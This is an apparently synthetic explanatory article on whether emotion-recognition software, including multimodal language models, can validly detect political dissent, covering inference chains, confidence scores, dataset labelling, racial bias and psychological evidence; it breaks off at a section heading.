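# Emotion recognition as a means of detecting political dissent: scientific validity, use and regulation

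## What emotion recognition claims to do, and what detecting dissent would require

Emotion recognition is the automated inference of a person's emotions or intentions from bodily signals. A camera, a microphone or a skin sensor records the signal, and software turns it into a label such as "angry" or a score for a state such as engagement. The field is also called emotion AI or affective computing, a term Rosalind Picard of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology coined in a 1995 technical report. Most of today's products date from the early 2010s, when deep learning, a form of machine learning that trains layered networks on very large sets of examples, became widespread.

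Much emotion recognition is used commercially. At a conference on government purchasing in Liverpool in February 2020, the Texan company Zenus ran 24 cameras that recorded small contractions in visitors' facial muscles at five to ten frames a second, and its software searched them for "happiness" and "engagement". Some vendors have promised much more. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019), a review of research on faces and feelings, quotes a web page on which Microsoft described emotions such as anger, contempt and fear as "cross-culturally and universally communicated with particular facial expressions".

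Some police forces, border agencies and party bodies have tested or bought software of this kind to find people who are hostile, disloyal or deceptive. They need it to judge individuals, which is harder than measuring a crowd's average response, as retailers do. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett told Scientific American that software will do better with crowds than with individuals, because a result slightly better than chance becomes meaningful over a large group.

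### Neighbouring technologies

Facial recognition identifies a person, usually by comparing their face with stored images, and it doesn't require the face to show any expression. Emotion recognition can be used on people who haven't been identified. Companies often sell the two together, and an agency looking for dissidents would want both, because a report that someone in an audience is angry is of little use to it without a name.

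Text sentiment analysis sorts written words by tone. It works on what a person chose to write, while emotion recognition works on what the body does, often unintentionally. The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* (February 2025) separate the two by whether they use biometric data, meaning personal data that come from technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. A program that infers anger from the rhythm of someone's typing therefore counts as emotion recognition, but one that infers it from the wording of an article does not. Some commercial products combine face, voice and the text of what a person said in a single score. Under the Act, emotion recognition outside workplaces and schools is generally classed as high-risk, not prohibited, so an authority may use a system that meets set requirements.

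Lie detection is harder to separate from emotion recognition. Falsehood is not an emotion, but many lie detectors infer it from signs of fear or strain. Marda and Jakubowska, who work for the rights organisations ARTICLE 19 and EDRi, describe an EU-funded border project that tried to detect from travellers' facial expressions whether they were being deceptive about their immigration claims. Such a system counts as emotion recognition because the definition covers intentions as well as feelings. Recital 18 of the EU AI Act also covers both, though it excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue.

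The European Commission counts concluding that a person is happy as emotion recognition, but not observing that the person is smiling. Barrett draws the same distinction on scientific grounds. She told Scientific American that measuring a movement and inferring its psychological meaning are "two separate things", and she says that advertised products routinely confuse them.

### Two theories of emotion

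How safe it is to go from the movement to the feeling depends partly on what emotions are, and psychologists disagree about that.

Basic emotion theory was developed mainly by the American psychologist Paul Ekman. In *An Argument for Basic Emotions*, Ekman (1992) argues that a small number of emotions, including anger, fear, sadness, enjoyment and disgust, evolved to deal with fundamental tasks of life, and that each has a distinctive signal shared by people everywhere. The theory is less rigid than its popular version. Ekman describes a family of more than 60 anger expressions, which vary with the event that provoked the anger and with whether the person is controlling or faking it. In all of them, the brows are lowered and drawn together, the upper eyelids are raised and the lips are tightened.

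On the constructionist view, which Barrett has developed, an emotion need not have such a core. *Putting Emotional Memories in Context* (2026) summarises the idea that an emotion arises as the brain makes sense of sensations from the body and the surroundings, using concepts learned from experience and from other people. "Anger" then names a varied collection of episodes in which a person may scowl, laugh or stay stoically wide-eyed, depending on the situation and the culture. Barrett's best-known illustration, which she takes up again in *Context Reconsidered*, is a close-up of a woman's face whose emotional meaning changes once the viewer learns that she is Serena Williams, triumphant after beating her sister Venus at the 2008 US Open.

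Both camps accept that expressions vary, but they disagree about how much, and about whether the variation is noise around a stable pattern or part of how emotion works. For anyone who wants to use the research, the dispute is about two measurable properties, reliability and specificity. Reliability is how often people who feel an emotion make the facial movement linked to it. Specificity is the extent to which that movement occurs only with that emotion. An expression can have one property without the other. If every angry person scowled, scowling would be perfectly reliable, but it would still be a poor sign of anger if people also scowled when confused, hungry or concentrating.

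### The inference chain

Suppose a camera records a man frowning during a leader's speech, and a system marks him as an opponent of the government. That conclusion depends on an inference chain, from the recorded signal to an expression label, from the label to a felt emotion, from the emotion to what it is about, from there to a political opinion, and from the opinion to likely conduct.

The software first has to detect a real movement of the man's brows, rather than a shadow or the resting shape of his forehead. In the Facial Action Coding System, which numbers facial muscle movements as "action units", coders record lowered brows as action unit 4. The software then has to attach the right word. "Frown" is ambiguous in English. Barrett and colleagues use it for the supposed face of sadness and call the supposed face of anger a scowl. Lowered brows are part of the expressions that researchers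 have proposed for anger, sadness, fear, pain and confusion, so "angry" is the right label only if the rest of the man's face fits too. Even on Ekman's account, lowered brows without raised eyelids and tightened lips do not make an anger expression.

*From label to felt emotion.* This step requires that the man actually be angry. He may be scowling because he has forgotten his glasses or is working out what a new tax will cost him. Inferring anger from a scowl means reasoning from an effect to one of its possible causes, which psychologists call reverse inference. Judging that inference requires knowing how often people who scowl are angry, which depends on what else makes people scowl and how common those causes are in the hall. Knowing how often angry people scowl is not enough.

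Even if the man is angry, his anger must also be about the government to count as dissent, and a face has no obvious way of showing what an emotion is about. The leader may have just described a factory owner who let workers die, in which case an angry listener may agree with the speech. The man may also be thinking about his brother-in-law. Ekman holds that onlookers can learn something from an expression about the event that led to it, such as learning from a disgusted face that the person has encountered something offensive, though he adds that systematic cross-cultural data were lacking. But the most an onlooker could learn this way is the kind of event. To link the anger to the leader, the system would need other evidence, such as which words of the speech coincided with the frown, and it would need to rule out that the man shared the leader's anger.

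Anger at a government announcement does not establish that someone opposes the government. A man can be furious at one announcement and remain loyal to the party that made it, and party members may have more reason than most to care about its mistakes. Emotions in Ekman's sense start and pass quickly, and he separates them from moods and lasting emotional attitudes. Opposition to a government is lasting, so the man's brief anger would indicate dissent only if it came from a settled view. For a state that wants to find its opponents, missing them matters as much as misidentifying loyal people. Someone who has despised the leader for twenty years may feel nothing during a speech, or may hide what he feels. ARTICLE 19, which campaigns for a ban on the technology, points out that people commonly keep a straight face or smile when sad. They have a particular reason to do so where a frown can bring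 trouble.

Inferring conduct from opinion requires that the man be likely to act on his view, for example by joining a protest, leaking a document or attacking someone. Most people who dislike their government do none of these things in a given month, and a frown does not show whether someone has the means, a plan or companions.

The chance of a mistake somewhere in the inference grows with each step. Suppose each step is right 80 per cent of the time when the steps before it were right. All four steps leading to "he opposes the government" would then be right about 41 per cent of the time, and adding the step to conduct would lower the figure to 33 per cent. An agency may still arrest a real opponent after a faulty inference, but only by luck.

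### What a state might be looking for

How much of the chain a state needs depends on what it means by dissent. Dissent can mean privately opposing a government or ruling party, expressing that opposition, or acting on it, and each of these is a different thing to detect.

Using emotion recognition to identify a private opinion depends on every step in the inference up to the opinion. Emotion recognition also seems most useful here, because the person has said nothing and there may be no other record of their opinion.

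Emotion recognition adds little when opposition is expressed. If the man shouts at the leader or posts a complaint that evening, his words are the evidence. The exception is if a government treats the face itself as expression and requires citizens to look enthusiastic. It then needs only the beginning of the chain, in which the camera shows that the man did not smile, whatever he felt. Software that is useless for discovering opinions could still make people act enthusiastic. ARTICLE 19 warns of a similar effect, in which people conform to "good" forms of self-expression for fear that a system will class them as suspicious.

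Detecting planned action requires every step in the chain. Officials can defend this aim most easily, because preventing violence is a legitimate police task, but it is also the furthest removed from what a camera records.

### Agreement with labels, and validity

Developers usually report a system's accuracy, which they measure against the ground truth, the answers they treat as correct when they train or test the system. The correct answer is easy to supply for a picture of an apple. For emotions, it is usually an observer's label. Someone looks at a photograph and decides that the person in it seems angry, and the software learns to reproduce that decision. Scientific American describes such systems as learning to mimic people's judgments of other people.

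A high score on such a test is evidence that the software agrees with the labels. It does not establish validity, which is whether a measure captures what it is said to measure. Ten observers and the software might all label the frowning man in the clip "angry". If he was squinting at a badly lit screen, they are all wrong despite agreeing perfectly, and the test would not reveal the error.

Barrett and colleagues argue that to establish validity, researchers must show that a person really is in the emotional state in question, preferably with objective measures that do not depend on an observer's impression or anyone's subjective report. They add that studies of expression almost never address whether the person is in that state. The standard is hard to meet because there is no agreed objective measure of anger to check the face against. Asking people how they feel is a partial substitute,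 since the answer at least comes from the person who has the feeling. Zenus says that its validation included live tests of this sort.

The difficulty is worse for dissent. Testing the whole chain would require knowing the true political opinions of the people on camera. The simplest way to learn them is to ask, but people who oppose a government that punishes opposition have a strong reason to lie. The government could use arrest records or informers' reports instead, but a system trained on those would learn to identify the people the police already suspect, and its agreement with the police would be little evidence of who opposes the government.

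### Hits, false alarms and base rates

Even with a trustworthy answer for each person, a single accuracy figure would not describe how a system performs. The hit rate is the share of the people sought, here the real opponents in the hall, whom the system flags. The false positive rate is the share of everyone else whom it wrongly flags. Neither means much alone, since a system that flags the entire audience has a perfect hit rate. The base rate is the share of the screened population who are the people sought. It depends on who is in the crowd, so changing the software does not change it.

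All of these figures depend on the kind of dissent being sought. In an unpopular government's audience, half the listeners may privately oppose the speaker, while perhaps nobody is planning an attack. The same video of the frowning man could then count as a hit in a search for private opinion and as a false positive in a search for planned action.

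## How software turns a face into an emotion label

Software covers only the beginning of the inference chain. Given video of the man frowning during the leader's speech, it returns a word, such as "angry", and a percentage. Commercial systems generally find and track the face, then measure how points on it move, then sort the result into a category, according to *A performance comparison of eight commercially available automatic classifiers* (Dupré, Krumhuber and colleagues, 2020).

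### From video to measurements

A face detector searches each frame and draws a box around anything that resembles a face. The confidence figure it returns concerns only whether a face is there. *The Body–Algorithm–Emotion Loop* (Shen, 2026) describes an art installation that plays on how easily people misread such figures. The screen shows a detector's confidence that a person is present, with the word "Happy" added.

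The software then aligns the face. It locates landmarks such as the corners of the eyes and mouth, and rotates and scales the face to a standard position so that a tilted head isn't mistaken for a lopsided expression. *AffectNet* (Mollahosseini, Hasani and Mahoor, 2017) used 66 landmarks to prepare one of the largest collections of labelled faces. It also reports that most landmark detectors fail on the images in an older collection, FER-2013, which measure only 48 by 48 pixels. A wide-angle camera may record faces in the back rows of a hall at that size or smaller.

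Some systems then measure action units, the facial movements defined in the Facial Action Coding System. Ekman and Wallace Friesen developed that system for trained human coders. It describes movements and leaves the naming of emotions to separate rules. Under one set of rules, action unit 6 (raised cheeks) together with action unit 12 (raised lip corners) means happiness. EmotioNet, a collection of a million faces from the internet, uses finer categories. If the brows are raised (action units 1 and 2), the lip corners are up and the lips are parted (action unit 25), the label is "happily surprised". An error in detecting a movement carries over into the label. Mollahosseini and colleagues put the accuracy of EmotioNet's automatic coding at about 80 per cent when checked against trained coders.

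Other systems skip the action units and use a convolutional neural network, which passes an image through layers of small filters. Training adjusts the filters until the network's outputs match the labels on the training images. For each face, the network produces a long list of unnamed numbers called learned features. These work better than hand-designed measurements when lighting and head position vary, but nobody can simply look up whether the network responded to the man's brows or to a shadow across his forehead.

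### Why "87% angry" is not the chance that he is angry

The classifier gives each emotion on its list a raw score, which can be any number. Neural classifiers usually convert these scores to percentages with a formula called softmax:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ)]

Here zᵢ is the raw score for emotion i, n is the number of emotions on the list, and exp(z) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power z. The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the total makes the results add up to 100 per cent.

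Suppose the frowning man scores 3 for angry, 1 for neutral and −1 for happy. The exponentials of these scores are 20.09, 2.72 and 0.37, which add up to 23.17. Dividing each by that total gives 86.7 per cent angry, 11.7 per cent neutral and 1.6 per cent happy, so the screen shows "87% angry".

That figure depends on which labels are on the list. If the developer had included "concentrating" and the man had scored 3 for that too, the percentage for anger would drop to 46, though neither his face nor his raw score for anger had changed. The percentages depend only on the gaps between raw scores, so raw scores of −2, −4 and −6 would also produce 87 per cent. A face that fits none of the categories well can therefore still get a high percentage for the closest one.

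The percentage also depends on how far training has spread the scores apart. If all three scores were halved, their ranking would stay the same, but the man's anger percentage would fall to 67 per cent. Jamróz, Wysocka and Garbat (2026) warn in *Weaknesses of Facial Emotion Recognition Systems* that well-trained models can assign high confidence to wrong labels. Developers can correct for this by calibrating the percentages against labelled images. If the calibration were perfect, annotators would also have labelled as angry about 87 of every 100 test faces marked "87% angry". That would be useful to know, but it would describe agreement with annotators on test images and would use no information about what the man felt.

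With video, the software produces new percentages for every frame, so someone also has to decide how to combine them. Developers often average over neighbouring frames so that a blink doesn't change the label. Dupré and colleagues, who needed one label per video, converted each percentage p to odds, p/(1 − p), and added up the odds over the whole clip. This gives great weight to frames with very high scores, because a score of 87 per cent has odds of 6.7 and a score of 99 per cent has odds of 99. A clip with one frame at 99 per cent happy and fourteen at 87 per cent angry, which is more than half a second of their video, would be labelled happy by this method and angry by plain averaging.

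### Valence and arousal

Some systems return two numbers instead of an emotion word, each usually on a scale from −1 to 1. Valence is how positive or negative the person's emotional state appears, and arousal is how agitated or calm it appears. A furious face would have negative valence and high arousal, and a bored one would have low arousal.

Observers agree more about valence than about arousal. When two annotators rated the same AffectNet images, their ratings had a correlation of 0.82 for valence and 0.57 for arousal, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Mollahosseini and colleagues suggest that a person's level of excitement is hard to judge from a still picture.

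Scoring a face on valence and arousal avoids forcing a mixed expression into one category. Cardia Neto, Ferrari and Berretti (2026), in *Revisiting Emotions Representation for Recognition in the Wild*, compare using a single label to having to call a cyan object either green or blue. But valence and arousal lose distinctions that a search for dissent would need. Anger and disgust overlap heavily on the two scales, so Cardia Neto and colleagues added a third, dominance, to help separate them. Existing collections of faces rated for valence and arousal have no dominance ratings, so the researchers estimated dominance from the other two numbers and the emotion label.

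### Where the right answers come from

All of these outputs are modelled on some ground truth, which developers have obtained in several ways. The simplest is to tell people what to show. For JAFFE, a collection from 1998, ten Japanese women posed six expressions on request, and the instruction served as the label. Later developers wanted more variety and took clips from films. DFEW, a widely used video collection, has 16,372 of them. An actor playing an angry man tries to show anger to an audience, whereas a disaffected party member would try to hide it.

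Mollahosseini and colleagues collected the images in AffectNet from search engines. Their queries combined emotion words with words for age, gender and ethnicity, as in "furious young lady", and native speakers wrote equivalents in five other languages. The team ran 1,250 queries and kept more than a million images. The search terms often did not match the faces. Annotators labelled 12 per cent of the images from queries for anger as angry and almost 30 per cent as happy, probably because people prefer to publish pleasant pictures of themselves.

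Twelve annotators labelled 450,000 of the images. Most images had only one annotator, but two people independently labelled 36,000 of them and agreed on 60.7 per cent. These 36,000 images became the test set. When the two annotators disagreed, the researchers used the label that matched the emotion in the search query, or picked one of the two at random if neither matched. By their figures, they picked at random for more than a quarter of the test set, so a model could have labelled every face sensibly and still scored well below 100 per cent.

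More votes per image make the labels steadier. *Training Deep Networks for Facial Expression Recognition with Crowd-Sourced Label Distribution* (2016) describes how ten crowd workers relabelled each image in FER-2013. The majority of three workers matched the result from all ten only 46 per cent of the time, while the majority of seven matched it more than 80 per cent of the time. In *Label quality in AffectNet*, Kim and Wallraven (2021) asked 13 people to label 800 AffectNet faces, and 83 per cent of the votes differed from the original label. They had picked faces that looked confusing, so the figure doesn't describe AffectNet as a whole. Given a free choice, people moved many faces from negative emotions to "neutral" or "happy".

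Khan and Stinson (2025), in *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias*, tested whether image collections from the internet show natural behaviour, as they are supposed to. They judged that 46.5 per cent of a sample of 381 images from AffectNet and 35.3 per cent of a sample of 380 from RAF-DB, another large collection, were posed. They counted a smile as posed if the lip corners were raised and the lips parted but the cheeks were not raised. For other expressions, the signs of posing were recognisable actors in film scenes, plain single-colour backgrounds, and people who faced the camera in strong artificial light.

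Those percentages are rough because the criteria are circumstantial, and someone truly amused by a portrait photographer could count as posed. Khan and Stinson also drew equal numbers of images for each emotion, although both collections consist largely of happy faces, so the share of posed images in the full collections may differ. But even if the true figure were half as large, many of the "natural" faces used to train the software would be posed.

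### Language models that label faces

Since about 2023, users have been able to get an emotion label from a multimodal language model instead of a special-purpose classifier. In such a model, an image encoder turns the picture into numbers, a connector converts these into a form that the language model can process alongside words, and the language model writes an answer to a question about the picture. The user can ask which of eight emotions a face shows. An agency that already uses such a model for other work can therefore classify emotions without buying separate software.

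In *Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on 11,072 faces from the test portions of four standard collections. Guessing would be right about 13 per cent of the time. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, was right 61.6 per cent of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5 was right 23.2 per cent of the time. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5 tended to answer "neutral" when the image was blurry. Most models did well on happiness, but almost all failed on contempt. No model scored above 55 per cent on anger, which matters more to someone looking for political opponents.

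Some of these differences may come from how researchers prompted the models. *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* (Hallmen, Deuser and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a test in which four psychology experts had rated 2,500 computer-generated portraits for 40 emotions. The original researchers had asked each model to write out its ratings, and one of their prompts required exactly 25 emotions per face. Gemini 2.5 Flash did no better than chance with that prompt, but with a different one it came close to the level of agreement between two experts.

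Hallmen and colleagues instead asked eleven smaller, freely available models one yes-or-no question per emotion, such as whether the face expresses anger, and recorded the probability each model gave to "yes". They measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and focused on the five emotions the experts agreed on most. Agreement between two experts was 0.468. The models averaged 0.425 when scored on their written answers and 0.553 when scored on the probabilities. Using the probabilities, every model agreed with an individual expert better than another expert did. Anger was an exception, and the models' average for it was slightly below the experts' level.

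Hallmen and colleagues placed faces on the experts' scale by ranking the model's probabilities rather than using the percentages themselves. For one portrait, a model gave "yes" a probability of only 1.1 per cent for elation, although three of the four experts saw elation in it. Anyone who read that figure as the chance of elation would have ruled out elation, but it was higher than the model's figure for 84 per cent of the other portraits.

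This is strong evidence that current models can match expert observers on clear, front-facing portraits, but weaker evidence about people on camera. When Hallmen and colleagues repeated the comparison on 2,052 photographs of real people posing six expressions, their method helped only slightly and made two of the eleven models perform worse. Expert agreement is also a modest standard here, since agreement between two experts over all 40 emotions was only 0.202.

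### Faces from somewhere else

Developers usually hold back part of a collection for testing. The test faces are new to the software, but they come from the same sources as the training faces, and the same annotators labelled them. A police force would use the software on faces from its own cameras.

To see how much this matters, Jamróz and colleagues took three leading classifiers, trained each on three internet collections in turn, and tested every version on all three. These are their accuracy figures for POSTER++, the strongest of the classifiers:

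| Trained on | Tested on AffectNet | Tested on RAF-DB | Tested on ExpW |
|---|---|---|---|
| AffectNet | 67% | 75% | 54% |
| RAF-DB | 49% | 92% | 52% |
| ExpW | 42% | 77% | 73% |

A developer who trained on RAF-DB could advertise 92 per cent accuracy for software that would be right about half the time on faces from the other two collections. Another classifier, DAN, fell from 76 per cent on RAF-DB to 37 per cent on ExpW. Some of the loss comes from differences between the pictures, and some from annotators applying labels such as fear and surprise differently. The cause hardly matters to a buyer, because new footage would differ from the training data in both respects.

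Accuracy also hides failures on rare emotions. If nine in ten people in an audience look neutral, software that labels everyone neutral is 90 per cent accurate but finds no anger. Jamróz and colleagues therefore also report the F1 score, which for anger combines the share of angry faces that the software finds with the share of its "angry" labels that are right. Averaging the scores for all emotions gives rare ones the same weight as common ones. On ExpW, POSTER++ was 73 per cent accurate but had an average F1 score of only 50 per cent. When the researchers tested the ExpW-trained version on AffectNet, it did by far the worst on anger, disgust and fear, the emotions with the fewest examples in ExpW.

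Commercial products had similar trouble in the comparison by Dupré and colleagues, though the versions tested are now long out of date. They ran eight products, including ones from Microsoft, Affectiva and Emotient, on 937 short videos. In about half the videos people posed an emotion on request, and in the rest students reacted to film and television scenes. Fourteen human raters matched the videos' labels 72 per cent of the time, compared with 48 to 62 per cent for the products. The best two products came close to the human raters on posed expressions, but most products did worse on spontaneous ones.

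Software can recognise expressions better than people when the pictures are uniform enough. In *Automatic Facial Expression Recognition in Standardized and Non-standardized Emotional Expressions*, the product FaceReader recognised standardised expressions significantly better than human raters did. But Dupré and colleagues cite an earlier test in which a program recognised 89 per cent of intense, stereotyped expressions and only 21 per cent of subtle ones, while human observers recognised 88 and 79 per cent. Someone trying to keep a straight face in front of officials would show subtle expressions at most.

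The evidence on spontaneous anger is especially thin. Of the 470 spontaneous videos that Dupré and colleagues used, 196 were labelled as happiness and only three as anger, based on the judgement of the people who assembled the collection. The study therefore can't establish how well any of the products recognised real anger.

### Racial differences

Errors may also affect some groups more than others. In *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions*, Rhue (2018) ran official portraits of professional basketball players through two commercial services, Face++ and Microsoft's Face API. The portraits suit this comparison because the players are similar in age, clothing and pose. In an article for The Conversation, *Emotion reading tech fails the racial bias test*, Rhue reports that across 400 photographs, Face++ rated Black players twice as angry as white players on average, and Microsoft's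 service rated them three times as contemptuous.

Face++ gave portraits of Darren Collison, who is Black, and Gordon Hayward, who is white, nearly equal scores for smiling (48.7 and 48.1 out of 100). But it rated Collison 27 per cent angry and Hayward 0.13 per cent angry. Across the whole set of portraits, Face++ rated Black players angrier at every degree of smiling. Microsoft's service treated ambiguous expressions differently by race, but the gap closed as the smiles widened.

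Khan and Stinson looked for the same problem in two newer classifiers, one trained on AffectNet and the other on RAF-DB. They ran both on FairFace, a collection of 108,000 faces that observers have labelled by apparent race, and examined 2,650 of the results. Of the Black faces that the classifiers labelled angry, sad, contemptuous or disgusted, 84 per cent were smiling or neutral (33 per cent smiling, 51 per cent neutral). The figure for white faces with those labels was 56 per cent (23 per cent smiling, 33 per cent neutral). Results for East Asian and Indian faces were similar to those for Black faces.

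These shares describe only the faces with negative labels, so they do not give the proportion of smiling Black people whom the software would call angry. They would also differ between groups if people in one group scowled more often in the FairFace pictures than people in another. Khan and Stinson suspect that the cause is a lack of training examples, since only 4 per cent of the images they sampled from AffectNet and RAF-DB showed people with the darkest skin. That was too few to test whether the original annotators had also been biased. Still, two studies using different software and photographs found errors in the same direction, with the software attributing hostility to people who showed none.

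### What a high benchmark score establishes

A benchmark is a fixed set of test images with a fixed scoring rule, and its difficulty depends partly on what its makers leave out. Ten annotators voted on each film clip in DFEW, and the benchmark uses only the clips on which at least six agreed, which excludes about a quarter. In *When Models Disagree with the Majority*, Pandey, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues (2026) tested multimodal language models on the remaining 11,697 clips, using sixteen evenly spaced frames from each. They trained a version of Qwen3-VL, an open Chinese model, on other DFEW clips, and it gave the majority's answer 75 per cent of the time.

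The model did much better on faces that people found clear. Averaged over the seven emotions, it was right 82 per cent of the time when all ten annotators had agreed and 52 per cent when only six had. Many of its errors were also reasonable. On clips that had divided the annotators, 69 per cent of its wrong answers matched at least one annotator's vote, compared with about 41 per cent when the researchers shuffled the wrong answers among similar clips. Counting every departure from the majority as an error understates how well the software imitates people, while leaving out the most disputed clips overstates it.

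So a high score shows that software can reproduce the majority's label on material collected, selected and labelled in the same way. That is enough for some purposes, such as helping a film studio check whether the faces in a trailer look frightened to viewers. A security agency would first have to hire annotators to label footage from its own cameras, then compare the software's labels with theirs separately for each emotion and each group of people. If the software passed, it could replace the annotators, but their labels would not establish that the frowning man was angry.

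## Whether facial movements reveal what a person feels

Annotators and software can agree that a man frowning during a political leader's speech looks angry, but how reliably his frown indicates anger depends on how closely people's facial expressions match their feelings. Tcherkassof and Dupré (2020) observe in *The emotion–facial expression link* that the developers of several automatic tools assumed a close connection while psychologists were still disputing it.

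The 2019 review by Barrett and colleagues is the fullest examination of the link between facial movements and emotion. Its five authors came from different theoretical traditions and wrote for people outside emotion research who want to use its findings. They concentrated on anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise because researchers have studied these six emotions far more than any others.

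### Four tests for an expression

Barrett and colleagues think researchers should call a scowl an expression of anger only if it passes four tests: reliability, specificity, validity and generalisability. Generalisability means that the results hold up in other studies, outside the laboratory and among other peoples. If a scowl fails any of the four, they think researchers should just call it a scowl.

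They took their cut-offs from earlier work by basic emotion researchers. A rate of 70 to 90 per cent is strong evidence, 40 to 69 per cent is moderate, 20 to 39 per cent is weak, and anything lower is no support at all. These cut-offs are conventions, and their inventors meant them for studies in which observers name the emotion in a photograph. A movement that only a third of angry people made could still be a good sign of anger if almost nobody else made it. That is why specificity matters so much to anyone reading faces, and it is where the evidence is thinnest:

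| Whose faces, and how researchers obtained them | Reliability | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Adults in developed countries, spontaneous | Weak | Unknown |
| Adults in developed countries, posed | Weak to strong | Unknown |
| Adults in small, remote societies, spontaneous | Unknown | Unknown |
| Adults in small, remote societies, posed | Weak to strong | Unknown |
| Newborns, infants and toddlers | Unsupported | Unsupported |
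| People blind from birth | Unsupported to weak | Unsupported |

Specificity is mostly unknown because few studies report how often people make the expected face without feeling the emotion. Researchers testing whether angry people scowl tend to make people angry and watch their faces. They seldom also check how often people scowl when they are confused, hungry or straining to read small print.

Validity is even harder to establish, because researchers need a way of knowing what a person feels that doesn't rely on the face. In a 1983 experiment, for example, researchers gave each baby a cookie, then took it away and left it in view. The babies scowled, and the researchers concluded that they were angry, although they could also have been confused or generally upset. Members of the same team later decided that the lowered brows and pressed lips went with distress of any kind. Researchers can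 ask adults what they feel, and most studies treat the answer as true, but some people don't notice their feelings or can't put them into words.

### How often the expected face appears

Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, pooled studies that had measured both people's emotions and their facial expressions. People made the complete predicted expression, as coded with the Facial Action Coding System, about 13 per cent of the time. The figure rose to 23 per cent when the analysis included partial expressions and other coding methods. The average correlation between how intensely people felt an emotion and how intensely they showed it was 0.30, where 0 is no relationship and 1 is a perfect one. The link was strongest for disgust and weakest for surprise.

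Barrett and colleagues had relied on an earlier version of the analysis, which covered 76 studies and 4,487 participants. Its averages were similar, at 22 per cent and 0.31. The rates for individual emotions ranged from 11 to 35 per cent, so even the highest was in the "weak" range.

An experiment described in *Microexpressions Are Not the Best Way to Catch a Liar* illustrates these averages. People watched the scene from *The Shining* in which Jack Nicholson's character, carrying an axe, is about to attack his terrified wife. Of the fourteen viewers who reported only disgust, one made the facial expression predicted for that emotion. None of the eleven who reported surprise made the predicted expression. Only two viewers reported fear, and both made the predicted expression.

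Strong feelings outside the laboratory don't seem to produce the predicted expressions more reliably. Barrett and colleagues cite two field studies of judo fighters who had just won their matches. The researchers looked for the Duchenne smile, in which the cheeks rise along with the lip corners, and which many psychologists have considered the sign of real happiness. Only 8 of 55 winners smiled this way in one study and 25 of 119 in the other. All eight in the smaller study were interacting with someone at the time. Facing an audience predicted the smile better than how happy a winner said he was.

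People make the predicted expressions much more often when researchers ask them to pose. In one study, students in Canada and Gabon read definitions of emotions, practised in front of a mirror and then made faces that their friends would understand. In another, students in China, India, Japan, Korea and the United States acted out short scenarios. Both studies found moderate to strong agreement with the predicted expressions for anger, fear and surprise, less for happiness, and little for disgust and sadness. Barrett and colleagues take this as evidence of what people believe about expressions. There is also some evidence that deliberate and involuntary facial movements depend on different neural circuits. If so, posed faces would be a poor guide to spontaneous ones even if people's beliefs were accurate.

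Even posed expressions depend on the instructions people get. *Facial Expressions of Basic Emotions in Japanese Laypeople* (2019) reports a study in which people copied photographs of the standard expressions and also reacted to scenarios. They produced clear expressions of every target emotion when copying, but only of happiness and surprise when reacting to scenarios.

### Is a correlation of 0.30 large or small?

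Basic emotion theorists interpret the same meta-analysis quite differently. In *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals*, Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023) point out that the association is up to 1.5 times as large as the average effect in social psychology, and larger than 76 per cent of the effects reported in earlier meta-analyses across personality and social psychology. They also object that Durán and Fernández-Dols's main analyses excluded studies that followed the same person through different emotional states, and that the analysis of happiness excluded studies of amusement. They expect that including these studies would have made the association even larger.

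The objection about excluded studies is serious. Some people's faces move much more than others', so comparing different people mixes differences in feeling with differences in expressiveness. Comparing the same person at different times avoids this problem. But a security camera usually films strangers, with no record of how they look when calm.

Witkower and colleagues have a good case for the theory. If emotions had nothing to do with the predicted faces, the correlation would be near zero, and it isn't. But a correlation that is large by the standards of psychology can still be of little help in judging one person. Suppose that the strength of people's feelings and the strength of their expressions both follow a bell curve, with a correlation of 0.30 between them. An expression stronger than the median would then accompany a feeling stronger than the median about 60 per cent of the time,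 compared with 50 per cent by chance.

The two sides disagree more about what to compare the numbers with than about the numbers themselves. *Faking It Isn’t Making It*, a 2025 paper that calls for more research on spontaneous expressions, cites both the meta-analysis and the reply. It describes general agreement that some facial displays accompany particular emotions more often than chance, and calls the relationship "weak and variable".

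### Software and people who feel unsafe

Most of this research relied on human coders. *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (van Elburg, Gkentsidis and colleagues, 2025) compared the output of software with people's running reports of how they felt. Thirty-two people sat in a moving simulator that reproduced a drive recorded on a test track. The car took a bend and braked for a stop sign, either gently or sharply, and in some runs a pedestrian crossed in front of it. A webcam filmed the participants while they turned a knob to rate their comfort from 0 (extremely uncomfortable) to 10 (extremely comfortable).

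Participants reported significant discomfort in the bend and under braking. With the sharper driving style, comfort dropped twice as much with the pedestrian as without. The software could analyse 24 participants and detected no facial reaction to the critical event in 15 of them. Of the other nine, eight showed a happy expression and four showed surprise, so at least three showed both. The software never labelled fear as the dominant expression.

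Most participants were probably uneasy rather than afraid, since an emergency stop button was within reach and nobody pressed it or mentioned wanting to. The result therefore doesn't show that terrified people look calm. The head-mounted eye tracker that participants wore may also have hidden some movement around their eyes. Still, unease is closer than terror to what a disaffected listener would feel during a speech, and the software missed it in most people and labelled it as happiness in most of the rest.

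Van Elburg and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which passengers rode through critical situations in a driving simulator. Software labelled 94.3 per cent of some 31,000 images neutral, 4.4 per cent happy and none fearful. The expressions were almost useless for identifying a frightened passenger, but they carried some information about groups of passengers, because the mix of expressions differed depending on whether passengers believed that a man, a woman or an automated system was driving.

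Muscles in a face that looks still may be contracting too slightly to see. Electrodes on the skin can detect these contractions, but most studies that use them cover between one and six muscles, and Barrett and colleagues found none that had measured natural expressions in everyday life. A camera across a hall would not pick up such contractions.

### What else makes people scowl

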